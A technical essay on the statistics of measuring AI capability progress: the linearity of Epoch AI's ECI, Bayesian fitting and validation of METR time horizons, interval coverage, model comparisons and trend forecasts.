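Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is doubtful, because the size of a step depends on the assumed curve. Epoch AI also says that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

Suppose that three successive AI models score 20%, 50% and 95% on the same benchmark. The curve converts those scores into abilities, and different curves give different answers to how the later gain compares with the earlier one:

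| Assumed curve | Later gain divided by earlier gain |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.5 |
| Cumulative normal | 2.0 |
| Logistic | 2.1 |
| Cauchy | 4.6 |

All four curves can reproduce the three scores exactly. A second benchmark provides some check if the same AI models all score in its middle range, because its scores should then agree with the abilities estimated from the first. But this requires that both benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in difficulty and slope, and there is no particular reason to expect that of a multiple-choice science test and a set of programming tasks. For two AI models released several years apart, there is often no benchmark on which both score in the middle range, and the comparison of step sizes then depends entirely on the assumed shape.

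The shape of a capability curve depends on how the ability scale is labelled. If we replace each ability C with E = e^C and write the expected score as σ(α (ln E − D)), every prediction stays the same, but an ability that rose by a constant amount each year now grows exponentially. Both versions fit the data equally well, so the analyst chooses between them by deciding what the curve should look like.

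METR's time horizons show how much the choice of scale can affect how fast progress appears. On the ECI, every doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 5 points, whether from 1 minute to 2 or from 6 hours to 12. Measured in hours, the latest doubling always adds as much as all earlier progress. Few people would say that AI improved as much in the past few months as it had since the first computers, which is some reason to prefer the logarithm. But an employer who pays by the hour might reasonably care about hours. Benchmark scores can't settle which scale is better, because that depends on what capability means.

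Changes in the mix of benchmarks cause a more practical problem. Benchmark designers choose tasks that will separate the next AI models, which in recent years has often meant mathematics and programming. When AI models improve quickly at these, the new benchmarks get steep slopes, and the fit gives steep benchmarks more weight. Near the middle of its range, a benchmark with a slope of 2 counts about four times as much towards the estimate of an AI model's ability as one with a slope of 1. The index can then gradually become a measure of mathematics and programming, and start rising faster when developers begin to concentrate on them.

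Epoch AI's own study of whether progress has accelerated is compatible with this. The three measures that showed an acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems without external tools, showed none, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The acceleration on the other three measures may well be real, but it is less clear that general ability has accelerated.

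Relabelling the scale changes neither the models' rankings nor their predicted scores. Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark, which for most purposes is more useful than the ECI value itself. Readers can use it to judge a 5-point gain by the change in expected score on FrontierMath or SWE-bench Verified, without assuming that all 5-point gains are equal.

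## Running the fit and testing it on held-out tasks

Suppose a Bayesian fit to METR's data gives each of 26 AI models a horizon and a slope, and each of 228 tasks a difficulty. That makes 280 unknowns, before counting the spreads. There is no formula for the posterior of such a fit, and trying ten values for every unknown would mean checking 10²⁸⁰ combinations. Analysts instead take a few thousand random draws from the posterior and summarise those. The whole job has six steps:

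1. Write down the statistical model and its priors, and simulate data from the priors to see whether they are plausible.
2. Invent data with chosen horizons, and check that the fit recovers them.
3. Fit the real results with several chains of draws, and check the chains.
4. Simulate new results from the posterior, and compare them with the observed ones.
5. Refit without some of the task families, and score the predictions for those families.
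6. Calculate each horizon in every draw, and report the median and the interval.

### Drawing from the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo produces the draws by moving randomly through the possible values of the unknowns. In the simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, each step proposes a small random change. If the posterior density is higher at the new values, the chain moves there. If it is lower, the chain moves with a probability equal to the new density divided by the old one, and otherwise records the old values again. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability.

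In the earlier example of 6 passes in 8 runs with a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to p⁶(1 − p)². Suppose the chain is at p = 0.70. The posterior is 5% higher at 0.75, so the chain always accepts a proposal to move there. It is half as high at 0.90, so the chain accepts that proposal half the time. The chain uses only the ratio of the two heights, so there is no need to calculate the constant that makes the posterior total 1.

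With hundreds of unknowns, almost every random change leads to much less probable values, so the simple version hardly moves. NumPyro, the software behind HiBayES, uses the No-U-Turn Sampler instead. This sampler treats the current values as the position of a ball on a surface that is lowest where the posterior is highest. It gives the ball a random push and uses the slope of the surface to calculate its path in small steps. The ball can travel far and still end up at probable values.

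Each draw is a complete set of parameter values, so the analyst can calculate h × (1/4)^(1/β) in every draw and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval for an 80% horizon. Combining the separate intervals for h and β would give the wrong answer because their errors are related.

### Checking the chains

Luettgau and colleagues recommend running four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up steps to tune the sampler, followed by 2,000 to 4,000 draws. Moss also ran four chains.

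A single chain can get stuck in one region without showing any sign of a problem. Analysts therefore start several chains in different places and compare them using R̂ ("R-hat"), which is roughly the spread of all the draws together divided by the typical spread within one chain. If every chain has a standard deviation of 1, but two centre on −0.5 and two on 0.5, R̂ is about 1.15, which is above the common upper limit of 1.01.

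Two-parameter item response models can fail this check because reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and slope leaves all the predictions unchanged. Two chains may therefore produce opposite rankings of the AI models. Requiring positive slopes rules out the reversed solution.

Successive draws also resemble each other. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. If each draw has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, 8,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 420. That is plenty for estimating a posterior mean, but only the equivalent of about ten independent draws fall beyond each end of a 95% interval. Luettgau and colleagues suggest an effective sample size at least as large as the number of draws in one chain, for example 4,000.

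The remaining check is for divergences in the ball's path. The software records a divergence when the surface bends so sharply that the small steps overshoot and the calculated path departs sharply from the true one. There should be very few, ideally none. Even a handful is a bad sign if they all occur in the same place, because the chains are then probably missing part of the posterior.

### Spreads close to zero

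Partial pooling creates such places. If the spread of slopes τ is 0.1, the 26 slopes can each lie about 0.1 from their average, but if τ is 0.01, they must all lie within about 0.01 of it. The posterior is therefore shaped like a funnel, becoming ten times narrower in each of 26 directions as τ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A step size that suits the wide part is far too large for the narrow part, so the chains rarely reach small values of τ. The fit then overestimates τ and pools too little. This is a risk for METR's slopes because the evidence suggests that their τ is small.

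The usual cure is to rewrite each slope as

βⱼ = μ + τ zⱼ, with zⱼ ~ Normal(0, 1).

The statistical model is the same as before, but the sampler now moves through μ, τ and the zⱼ, and the prior range of zⱼ does not depend on τ. HiBayES uses this "non-centred" form by default in its examples, but the original form can sample more efficiently when each AI model has enough data to determine its own slope precisely.

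### HiBayES on question sets

In its first example, HiBayES estimates how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers coding and reasoning questions. The regression for domain j is

correct answersⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ), log-odds of pⱼ = dⱼ, dⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ²).

Luettgau and colleagues plot the resulting 95% intervals beside conventional error bars, and conclude from the narrower bars that conventional methods are overconfident. But the bars show one standard error on each side, which corresponds to about 68% confidence. Conventional 95% intervals are practically the same as the Bayesian ones:

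| Domain | Questions | HiBayES, 95% | Conventional, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,257 | 44% to 49% | 44% to 50% |
| Reasoning | 6,768 | 83% to 85% | 83% to 85% |

The overall score does change. Pooling all the questions gives 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions, whereas HiBayES puts it midway between the two domains. Averaging the two domain percentages by hand does the same, giving 66%, so the difference comes from weighting the domains equally.

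The example's prior for σ is also too narrow, which a simulation would have revealed. The prior is half-normal with a scale of 0.1, but the two domains were 1.8 apart in log-odds. A gap that large has a probability of about one in a million under the prior. With thousands of questions, the data easily outweigh the prior for each domain's own score. But the prior still affects the uncertainty in the overall score, because that uncertainty depends on σ and there are only two domains to estimate σ from.

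A second example adds more levels, grouping benchmarks by domain and domains by AI model. It compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and finds clear differences on two, DS-1000 and BoolQ. Ordinary t-tests find clear differences on the same two. With this much data, the choice of method hardly affects the conclusions.

### HiBayES on agent tests

The third example is closer to METR's data. Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs per task and up to four levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks the runs either all passed or all failed, as in METR's suite. The regression is

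log-odds = AI model + difficulty level + γ × reasoning effort + task,

with a separate γ for each AI model at each difficulty level, and a beta-binomial distribution to allow for runs that agree. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones. The fit also gives values of γ near zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, but Luettgau and colleagues tested those two without reasoning only, so these values come from the prior.

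To test whether reasoning effort matters, they compared this fit with a simpler one using WAIC, an estimate of how well a fit would predict new data. This fit scored better, but it added both reasoning effort and a beta-binomial, so it could have scored better just by allowing for runs that agree. The estimates of γ are better evidence that reasoning effort matters.

GAIA has few runs per task but 11,650 in total, so the example provides little evidence about small datasets. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later used the HiBayES package to compare four methods on decreasing amounts of data. The hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results much as METR does. This stability is desirable, but it doesn't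 show that the estimates are accurate, because strong priors also make estimates less sensitive to the data.

Small datasets are also a problem for a rule that Luettgau and colleagues recommend, which treats two AI models as performing equally well if one's credible interval lies inside the other's. If two AI models each pass 5 of 10 runs, a flat prior gives both an interval from 23% to 77%. The intervals are identical, but the true pass rates could easily differ by 30 percentage points.

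### From evaluation logs to a fit

HiBayES reads the logs of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The HiBayES Workflow*, one configuration file controls five stages:

1. Loading turns each sample in the logs, meaning one attempt at one question or task, into a row of a table.
2. Processing cleans a copy of the table and leaves the original untouched.
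3. Modelling fits one or more statistical models, either built-in or custom.
4. Checking computes R̂, divergences, effective sample sizes and predictive scores, and plots simulated data for the analyst to approve.
5. Communication produces plots and tables.

Fitting horizons requires adding code that copies each task's length and family into the table, and a custom statistical model for the success curve. The example settings for the processing stage drop rows with a missing score, which makes an AI model look better if the score is missing because the AI model crashed or ran out of time. The example limits of 5 or 10 divergences are looser than the ideal of zero. The UK AI Security Institute's *Getting Started* guide describes the package as unfinished and tells users to expect bugs.

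### Simulated against observed results

After the chains pass their checks, the analyst takes many draws from the posterior and, for each draw, simulates a pass or fail for every run in the table. The analyst then compares the simulated and observed results on a specific quantity, such as the pass rate on very short tasks or the share of tasks that no AI model solves. If the observed value is unusual among the simulated ones, the statistical model does not capture some feature of the data. Nguyen and Fithian used the share of AI model and task pairs whose runs all passed or all failed, which revealed a problem with METR's independence assumption.

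They also plotted each AI model's fitted curve against its observed pass rates, grouping tasks into length bands that each span a factor of 4. In these plots, the logistic curve keeps falling between 2 and 30 minutes, where the observed pass rates are flat. The error bars are too narrow because they treat all runs as independent, so a small gap between a curve and the observed rates is not strong evidence against the curve.

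It helps to check averages as well as single tasks, because a prior that looks vague for every task can nearly fix the average difficulty of the suite. *Beyond Shared Thresholds* (2026), a study of survey attitudes, simulated answers from its priors and found wide ranges for single questions but narrower ones after pooling the questions, because independent variation partly averages out. Likewise, if 228 task difficulties vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.13.

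### What to leave out

A flexible enough statistical model can reproduce any data it was fitted to, so a harder test is to predict results left out of the fit. The choice of which results to leave out determines what the test measures.

Suppose an AI model passes all eight runs at half of the one-hour tasks and fails all eight at the other half. If the analyst leaves out one run at a time, a method that counts only the other seven runs at the same task predicts the missing result with 89% confidence and is always right. A success curve gives each run a 50% chance of success. The counting method predicts these left-out runs much better, but it can't usefully predict results on a task it has no data for.

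Holding out whole tasks is a better test than holding out individual results, but the model can still use similar tasks in the same family to predict the held-out scores. Holding out whole families removes most of that advantage.

| Left out | What still helps the prediction | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Other runs by the same AI model at the same task | Repeating a known attempt |
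| One AI model's runs on a family | Other AI models' results on that family | A new attempt at known tasks |
| All runs on a family | Task lengths, and results on other families | New kinds of task |

In the March 2026 review for METR, Barry used the design in the middle row. Other AI models' results don't affect METR's separate fits, but they would make a large difference to a fit that estimates each task's difficulty, because results from a dozen other models would already show how hard the missing tasks are. Nguyen and Fithian used the design in the bottom row, which is fairer for comparing fits with and without task difficulties. In that design, predictions for an unseen task have to average over its unknown difficulty, as a marginal horizon does.

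Many benchmarks don't label task families. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray automatically group similar prompts using numerical representations of their text. Their hierarchical fit reduced the average error by 4% to 73% on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts. Groups found this way could also be held out to test the fit.

Refitting is slow with Markov chain Monte Carlo, so analysts often estimate leave-one-out scores from a single fit by reweighting its draws as if one observation were missing. This works when each observation has little influence, but it tends to fail when a whole family is left out. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss used leave-one-out scores to compare trends in ability over time and found the scores nearly equal. But when one observation is left out, an AI model's other results still determine its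 ability almost as precisely. A poor trend would therefore score almost as well as a good one, so the similar scores are weak evidence about the trends.

### Scoring the predictions

Let p be the predicted chance of a pass. Nguyen and Fithian use three kinds of score, and lower is better for all of them:

- The log score is −ln p after a pass and −ln(1 − p) after a fail.
- The Brier score is (1 − p)² after a pass and p² after a fail.
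- The elementary score at level q is q if the AI model fails when p was above q, 1 − q if it passes when p was below q, and zero otherwise.

The elementary score tests one horizon directly. At q = 80%, a failure on a task shorter than the predicted 80% horizon adds a penalty of 0.8, and a pass on a longer task adds 0.2. If the true success rate at some length is r, the average penalty at that length is 0.8(1 − r) when the predicted horizon is longer and 0.2r when it is shorter. These are equal when r = 80%, so the average penalty is lowest when the predicted horizon matches the true one.

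| Prediction and result | Log score | Brier score | Elementary, 50% | Elementary, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, pass | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 60%, fail | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90%, fail | 2.30 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 99.9%, fail | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The log score penalizes a confident mistake far more than the other scores do. The elementary scores depend only on which side of the horizon a task is on, not on how confident the prediction is. This makes them noisy, so Nguyen and Fithian average each one over a window of 5 percentage points on either side of its level.

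The Brier score equals twice the average of the elementary scores over all levels from 0 to 100%. A fit's Brier score can therefore improve because of gains at levels that nobody reports, even while its 80% horizons get worse. A Murphy diagram, which plots the elementary score at every level, shows which levels an improvement comes from.

### The twelve measures

Nguyen and Fithian divide the 79 families into five groups of about equal size. They fit each statistical model five times, leaving out a different group each time, and score the predictions for the missing families. The four scores are the log score, the Brier score and the elementary scores at 50% and 80%. Each comes in three versions, which differ in how much a family counts. For a family of 16 tasks compared with a task alone in its family, the weights are:

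| Weighting | Family of 16 | Single task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tasks | 16 | 1 |
| Square root, as in METR's fit | 4 | 1 |
| Equal families | 1 | 1 |

Models 1 and 2 beat the common slope on the 12 measures formed by combining four scores with three weightings. These results are not independent, because every measure uses the same runs and the Brier score is itself a mixture of elementary scores. Using several measures mainly prevents an analyst from choosing the one score that favours a preferred fit.

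None of the 12 scores can detect a wrong assumption about repeated runs. If a curve predicts 50% for a group of tasks, it gets the same scores whether the AI model passes half its runs on every task or all its runs on half the tasks and none on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian define another score to detect this, the full log-likelihood, which measures how probable the whole table of results is under the fit, including the agreement between runs. A fit can score well on it and still have poor success curves.

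### Whether the intervals are wide enough

Predictive scores depend on the fitted curve but not on the interval around it. A fit that gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours would get the same score whether the interval was 5 to 66 hours or 11 to 13 hours.

An interval method has the right coverage if its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. Coverage can be far too low if the analyst ignores correlation between runs. Suppose an analyst estimates an average pass rate from eight runs on each of many tasks and treats all the runs as independent, but runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The estimate is still unbiased, but its true variance is 4.5 times what the analyst calculates, so the 95% interval contains the true value only 64% of the time.

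Nobody knows the true horizon of a real AI model, so testing coverage requires simulated data. The analyst chooses true horizons, simulates a new suite of tasks and all the runs, fits the data, and records whether each interval contains the true horizon. *National Versus Domain* (2026), a study of official surveys, is a good guide to how many times to repeat this. It used 200 repetitions, which gives a measured coverage of 95% a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. It also reported both national coverage and the lowest coverage in any of 13 areas. The equivalent for horizons would be to report coverage for each AI model, since good average coverage could hide bad coverage for the most capable one.

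This test is still necessary when the chains appear to have converged. *AI4BayesCode* (2026), which tests AI-written samplers against reference versions, reports average coverage of about 95% for a hierarchical two-parameter item response model. For one COVID-19 model, coverage was 58% with both the AI-written and reference samplers, even though R̂ was 1.002. Since the two samplers agreed, poor sampling is unlikely to be the cause.

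Credible intervals do not guarantee coverage for every true value, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out. If the simulated truths come from the prior, a correct Bayesian fit has 95% coverage on average, which makes this a good test of the code. Coverage for a particular truth can be much lower. In the earlier pooling example, true slopes had an average of 0.7 and a spread of 0.1, and each separate estimate had a standard error of 0.1:

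| True slope | Coverage, separate fit | Coverage, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 78% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 41% |

Partial pooling gives narrower intervals with the right coverage across AI models as a whole, but the tradeoff is poor coverage for unusual models. The bottom rows are the most relevant for an evaluator who cares most about a surprising new AI model.

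*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested coverage for plain success rates by simulating 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. With few questions, only Bayesian intervals and Wilson intervals, a non-Bayesian method, reached their stated coverage. The textbook interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate fails badly, because after three passes in three attempts it runs from 100% to 100%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) also used simulated data with known answers, but to show that its Bayesian rankings of AI models stabilize with fewer samples. In Bulut's simulated leaderboards, described earlier, intervals from hierarchical fits had coverage below the stated 95%.

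The main analyses of METR's horizons have no such test:

| Analysis | Left out for scoring | Coverage of horizon intervals |
|---|---|---|
| METR's March 2026 review | One AI model's runs on one family | Not tested |
| Moss | Single observations | Not tested |
| Nguyen and Fithian | Whole families, in five groups | Not tested |

The lower end of Claude Opus 4.5's original interval was 1 hour 49 minutes. According to METR, this means that its code would give a shorter horizon for 2.5% of redrawn task suites. The interval describes how much the estimate varies with the choice of tasks, and the true horizon could still lie outside such intervals more or less often than 5% of the time. Moss expected the Bayesian intervals to be too narrow but did not measure by how much. Barry named simulations as future work.

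A useful simulation would include the complications that the fit leaves out, such as related tasks, runs that agree, errors in the human times and a success curve that isn't quite logistic. If the analyst simulates from the same assumptions as the fit, good coverage shows only that the code works. Computing time is manageable for METR's standard fit, although each interval needs its own bootstrap. Computing time is a bigger obstacle for Bayesian fits. Moss left out one extra trend because the Stan programs took so long to run, and a coverage test would need a couple of hundred of those runs.

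## Comparing AI models, estimating growth and forecasting

When two AI models have attempted the same tasks, the data may show which is better even if the intervals for their horizons overlap. In METR's January 2026 estimates, for example, o3 has a 50% horizon of 121 minutes, with an interval from 74 to 201, and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, by contrast, takes the overlap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a sign that METR's evaluation can't distinguish them, since it considers Claude 3.5 Sonnet obviously more capable.

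### Same tasks, related errors

Suppose AI models A and B each attempt the same 40 tasks, and A passes 24 and B passes 18. Their separate 95% intervals are about 45% to 75% and 30% to 60%, so they overlap a good deal. The evidence that A is better depends on which tasks each one passed:

| Tasks only A passed | Tasks only B passed | Chance of a split at least this favourable to A if they are equally good |
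|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 14 | 8 | 14% |

Both rows have the same pass rates and the same separate intervals. In the top row, A passed everything that B passed, which is fairly strong evidence that A is better.

Errors in different AI models' horizons are related for the same reason. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every AI model's horizon. They also found an average correlation of about 0.73 between different AI models' successes across tasks.

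Now suppose one AI model's estimated horizon is twice another's. Each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.30 in log₁₀ of the horizon, so each 95% interval extends a factor of about 4 in both directions. If the two errors have correlation ρ, the error in the gap has standard deviation

0.30 × √(2(1 − ρ)).

The gap itself is log₁₀ 2, which is also 0.30. With normal errors and no prior opinion about the gap, the probability that the first AI model is really ahead is as follows:

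| Correlation ρ | Error in the gap | Probability that the first is ahead | Ratio needed for 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 76% | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 84% | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 94% | 2.4 |

The two intervals stop overlapping only when one horizon is 15 times the other. Requiring that gap before concluding that the horizons differ is far too strict, even if the errors are independent.

METR has not published the correlation. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in January 2026 that error bars for comparing AI models are "a bit smaller" than those for single models. By the formula above, that requires a correlation above 0.5, so 0.8 may be too high. METR estimates horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Its intervals imply a 78% probability that Opus 4.5 is ahead if the errors are independent, 86% if their correlation is 0.5, and 96% if it is 0.8. The probability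 that GPT-5 is ahead of o3 is 90% even if the errors are independent.

A paired comparison can detect a difference between two setups even when their intervals overlap. When METR switched its evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran five AI models on its original tasks in both. o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes in Inspect (39 to 150). These intervals overlap almost completely, but in a paired test across the tasks, o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, as did GPT-4o.

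Some errors don't cancel when two AI models are compared. When METR dropped the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% while most others changed by less than 10%, so the chance inclusion of those tasks had mainly affected one AI model's estimate. Errors are probably also less correlated between AI models with very different horizons, because different tasks determine those horizons, but the gap between such models is usually too large to be in doubt.

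METR could get an interval for the gap between two AI models by changing its existing bootstrap to refit both models on the same resampled tasks in each repetition and record the ratio of their time horizons. A joint Bayesian fit with task difficulties needs no such change, since the analyst can count the posterior draws in which the first model is ahead, as Epoch AI does with its index.

### The probability of having passed a threshold

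The probability that an AI model has passed a stated horizon is the share of posterior draws above that horizon. This probability matters if a developer has promised stricter safeguards at that point.

Opus 4.6 shows how much a single estimate leaves out. Its horizon is about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. If we treat this interval as a posterior with median 12, and use a normal curve on the log scale with a different width on each side, we get these rough probabilities:

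| Threshold | Probability that Opus 4.6 has passed it |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 83% |
| 16 hours | 37% |
| 24 hours | 21% |
| 40 hours | 8% |

A rule that compares 12 hours with a 16-hour threshold would classify Opus 4.6 as safely below the threshold, even though there is more than a one-in-three chance that it is above. A threshold probability lets the policymaker decide how much risk of a late response to accept. For an AI model this close to the end of the suite, the upper rows are more reliable than the lower ones because the lower rows depend heavily on the assumed curve and, in a Bayesian fit, on the prior.

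Answering a question about several AI models at once requires joint draws, because the models' errors may be correlated. Suppose two AI models each have a 30% chance of having passed a threshold. The probability that at least one has passed it is 51% if their errors are independent, but 39% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

### Two ways to a growth rate

METR estimates growth in two stages. It first fits each AI model's horizon separately, then draws a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

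ln hⱼ = a + g dⱼ + errorⱼ,

where dⱼ is the release date and g is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / g. For AI models from 2023 onwards, METR gets 130.8 days, with an interval from 107 to 161.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss includes the trend line in the statistical model and pools the ability estimates towards it. The median estimate of the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's estimate is also 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.5 to 5.3, so the two methods nearly agree.

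METR's line and the joint fit could have disagreed because they weight the AI models differently. METR's line gives every horizon equal weight. In a joint fit, an AI model's weight is roughly proportional to 1 / (τ² + s²), where τ is the spread around the trend and s is the error in that model's horizon. With τ = 0.4 in the natural logarithm, o3 would get about two and a half times the weight of Opus 4.6, whose horizon is much less certain. However, Kwa and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted lines gave similar results on METR's 2025 data. Moss's slightly narrower interval leaves out errors in the human times, so it isn't evidence of better information.

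The main reason for the agreement is that shared errors affect the level of the trend more than its slope. An easy suite that multiplies every horizon by 1.5 moves the whole line up without changing its slope, which is also unchanged when human times are all wrong by the same factor. An error in only one horizon can change the slope. Suppose three AI models released a year apart have true horizons of 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours, so horizons double every six months. If the suite raises only the last one, to 6 hours, the fitted doubling time is 5.2 months.

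The same arithmetic works for intervals. Take 11 AI models released at even intervals over three years, with a true doubling time of 131 days and an error of 0.4 in the natural logarithm of each horizon:

| Correlation between errors | 95% range for the level at the midpoint | 95% range for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a factor of 1.3 either way | 116 to 150 days |
| 0.8 | a factor of 2.0 either way | 124 to 139 days |

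Correlated errors make the level much less certain and the slope more certain, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single horizon. METR's actual interval is wider than both ranges in the table, probably because the errors are not shared equally between short and long tasks.

Changes to the fit have had small effects on the estimated growth rate. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) replaced the logistic curve with a stepwise curve that can only fall as tasks get longer. This changed the doubling time from 121 to 130 days for 18 AI models released between March 2023 and December 2025. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, errors in the human task times also changed the doubling time by no more than 10%.

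Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR moved to its newer suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell while GPT-5's rose. An error common to all tasks would have moved all three horizons in the same direction. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. The new figure is within the old interval, but this is only weakly reassuring because the interval describes the variation expected with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the original 170, some in revised form.

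An error in the level still matters when forecasting dates from a trend. If every horizon is too long by a factor of c, AI models reach any threshold log₂ c doublings later than predicted. A factor of 10 means a delay of 14 months if horizons double every 4.3 months, and 23 months if they double every seven. Moss's dates for a one-month 80% horizon therefore depend on how the horizon is defined. Under the exponential trend, the mean is February 2029 for typical horizons and October 2030 for marginal ones. Moss puts the effect at no more than about a year, but under this trend it is 20 months.

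### Four trends through the same points

Growth rates describe the past, and the two methods agree about it. For a forecast, the analyst also has to choose the trend's shape. Moss tried four:

- A linear trend in ability, which makes horizons grow exponentially.
- A quadratic trend, in which growth speeds up.
- A power law, in which growth can speed up or slow down.
- A saturating trend, in which ability approaches a ceiling.

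("Linear" here refers to ability. When METR compares linear and exponential trends, it means a horizon that gains the same number of minutes each year, which fits its data badly.)

The leave-one-out scores of the four differ by at most about six points, too little to choose between them, and those scores are a weak test of trends anyway. The forecasts for the 50% horizon differ much more:

| Trend | One month, mean date | One month, 95% interval | 125 years, mean date |
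|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | almost never | | almost never |

Moss includes 125 years as a possible threshold for an AI system that can take over programmers' work. The quadratic trend reaches it two and a half years before the linear one.

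The intervals are narrow, but each is calculated as if its own trend were right. The linear trend's interval for one month excludes the quadratic trend's mean date. A forecaster could average the four trends' forecasts, but the result would depend heavily on the weights. Equal weights would give roughly a 25% chance that AI models never reach one month, because one of the four trends levels off.

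Curves that are almost indistinguishable over a few years can separate quickly afterwards. For example, over three years of data, a suitable straight line stays within 18% of a quadratic trend whose annual growth rate, in the natural logarithm of the horizon, rises by 0.3 each year. That gap is much smaller than the error in a typical single horizon. Six months after the data end, the quadratic gives a horizon 1.5 times as long as the straight line does, and three years after, 18 times as long.

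In Moss's fifth trend, ability becomes infinite at some date, which the data barely constrain. The data constrain the power law somewhat more, and its posterior did not support growth slower than exponential. But the saturating trend fits about as well, so this result shows only which way the power law bends when fitted to these data and doesn't rule out a slowdown.

Forecasts also differ because they use different lengths for a "month". METR uses 167 working hours, while Moss seems to assume a calendar month of about 720 hours. A trend at around four hours in late 2025, doubling every 4.3 months, would reach 167 hours by late 2027, almost a year before Moss's linear forecast. At that pace, going from 167 to 720 hours takes about nine months, nearly as much as the difference between Moss's linear and quadratic trends.

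### Older data and the break in the trend

Thomas Kwa replied to Moss that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that several of the trends would not fit those early years well. Kwa expected the linear trend and a power law with slight acceleration to fit the whole period best.

Moss then refitted all four trends to the older and newer data together. The trends' scores were even closer than before, at most about three points apart, so adding the older data did not show which trend fits best. The combined data have a kink around mid-2024 that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. Moss prefers to leave out the older AI models because the kink comes roughly where the newer data begin and the latest results matter most for a forecast.

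Kwa was right that the older data are relevant, but they are mostly evidence of a break in the trend. Korenblit's bent trend, which breaks in early 2024, is consistent with this. Mixing the bent trend with a straight line gives the best predictions when the bent trend gets 64% of the weight, but this doesn't mean there is a 64% probability that the bend is real.

The break matters for forecasting because it determines which data to extrapolate from. METR publishes doubling times for three periods. Starting each time from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, they lead to very different futures:

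| AI models used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 22 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 45 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 124 hours | February 2027 |

All three rows use a straight line and separate horizon estimates. Dropping the early AI models brings the last date forward by 17 months, considerably more than Moss's change from a linear to a quadratic trend. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months in November 2026, between the values in the bottom two rows.

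Cotra faced this choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and forecast a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured. The trend since 2024 gives a similar figure.

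Epoch AI's test for acceleration is closer to forecasting than Moss's scores are. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the results up to a certain date, measured their errors on later AI models, then moved the date forward and repeated this. The main score used predictions up to six months ahead. Epoch AI also prepared the data in several ways, including one that fills in values between releases so that periods with frequent releases don't count for more.

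Three of the four measures, including METR's horizons, showed acceleration. Two straight lines gave the best predictions overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI gives no precise growth rate.

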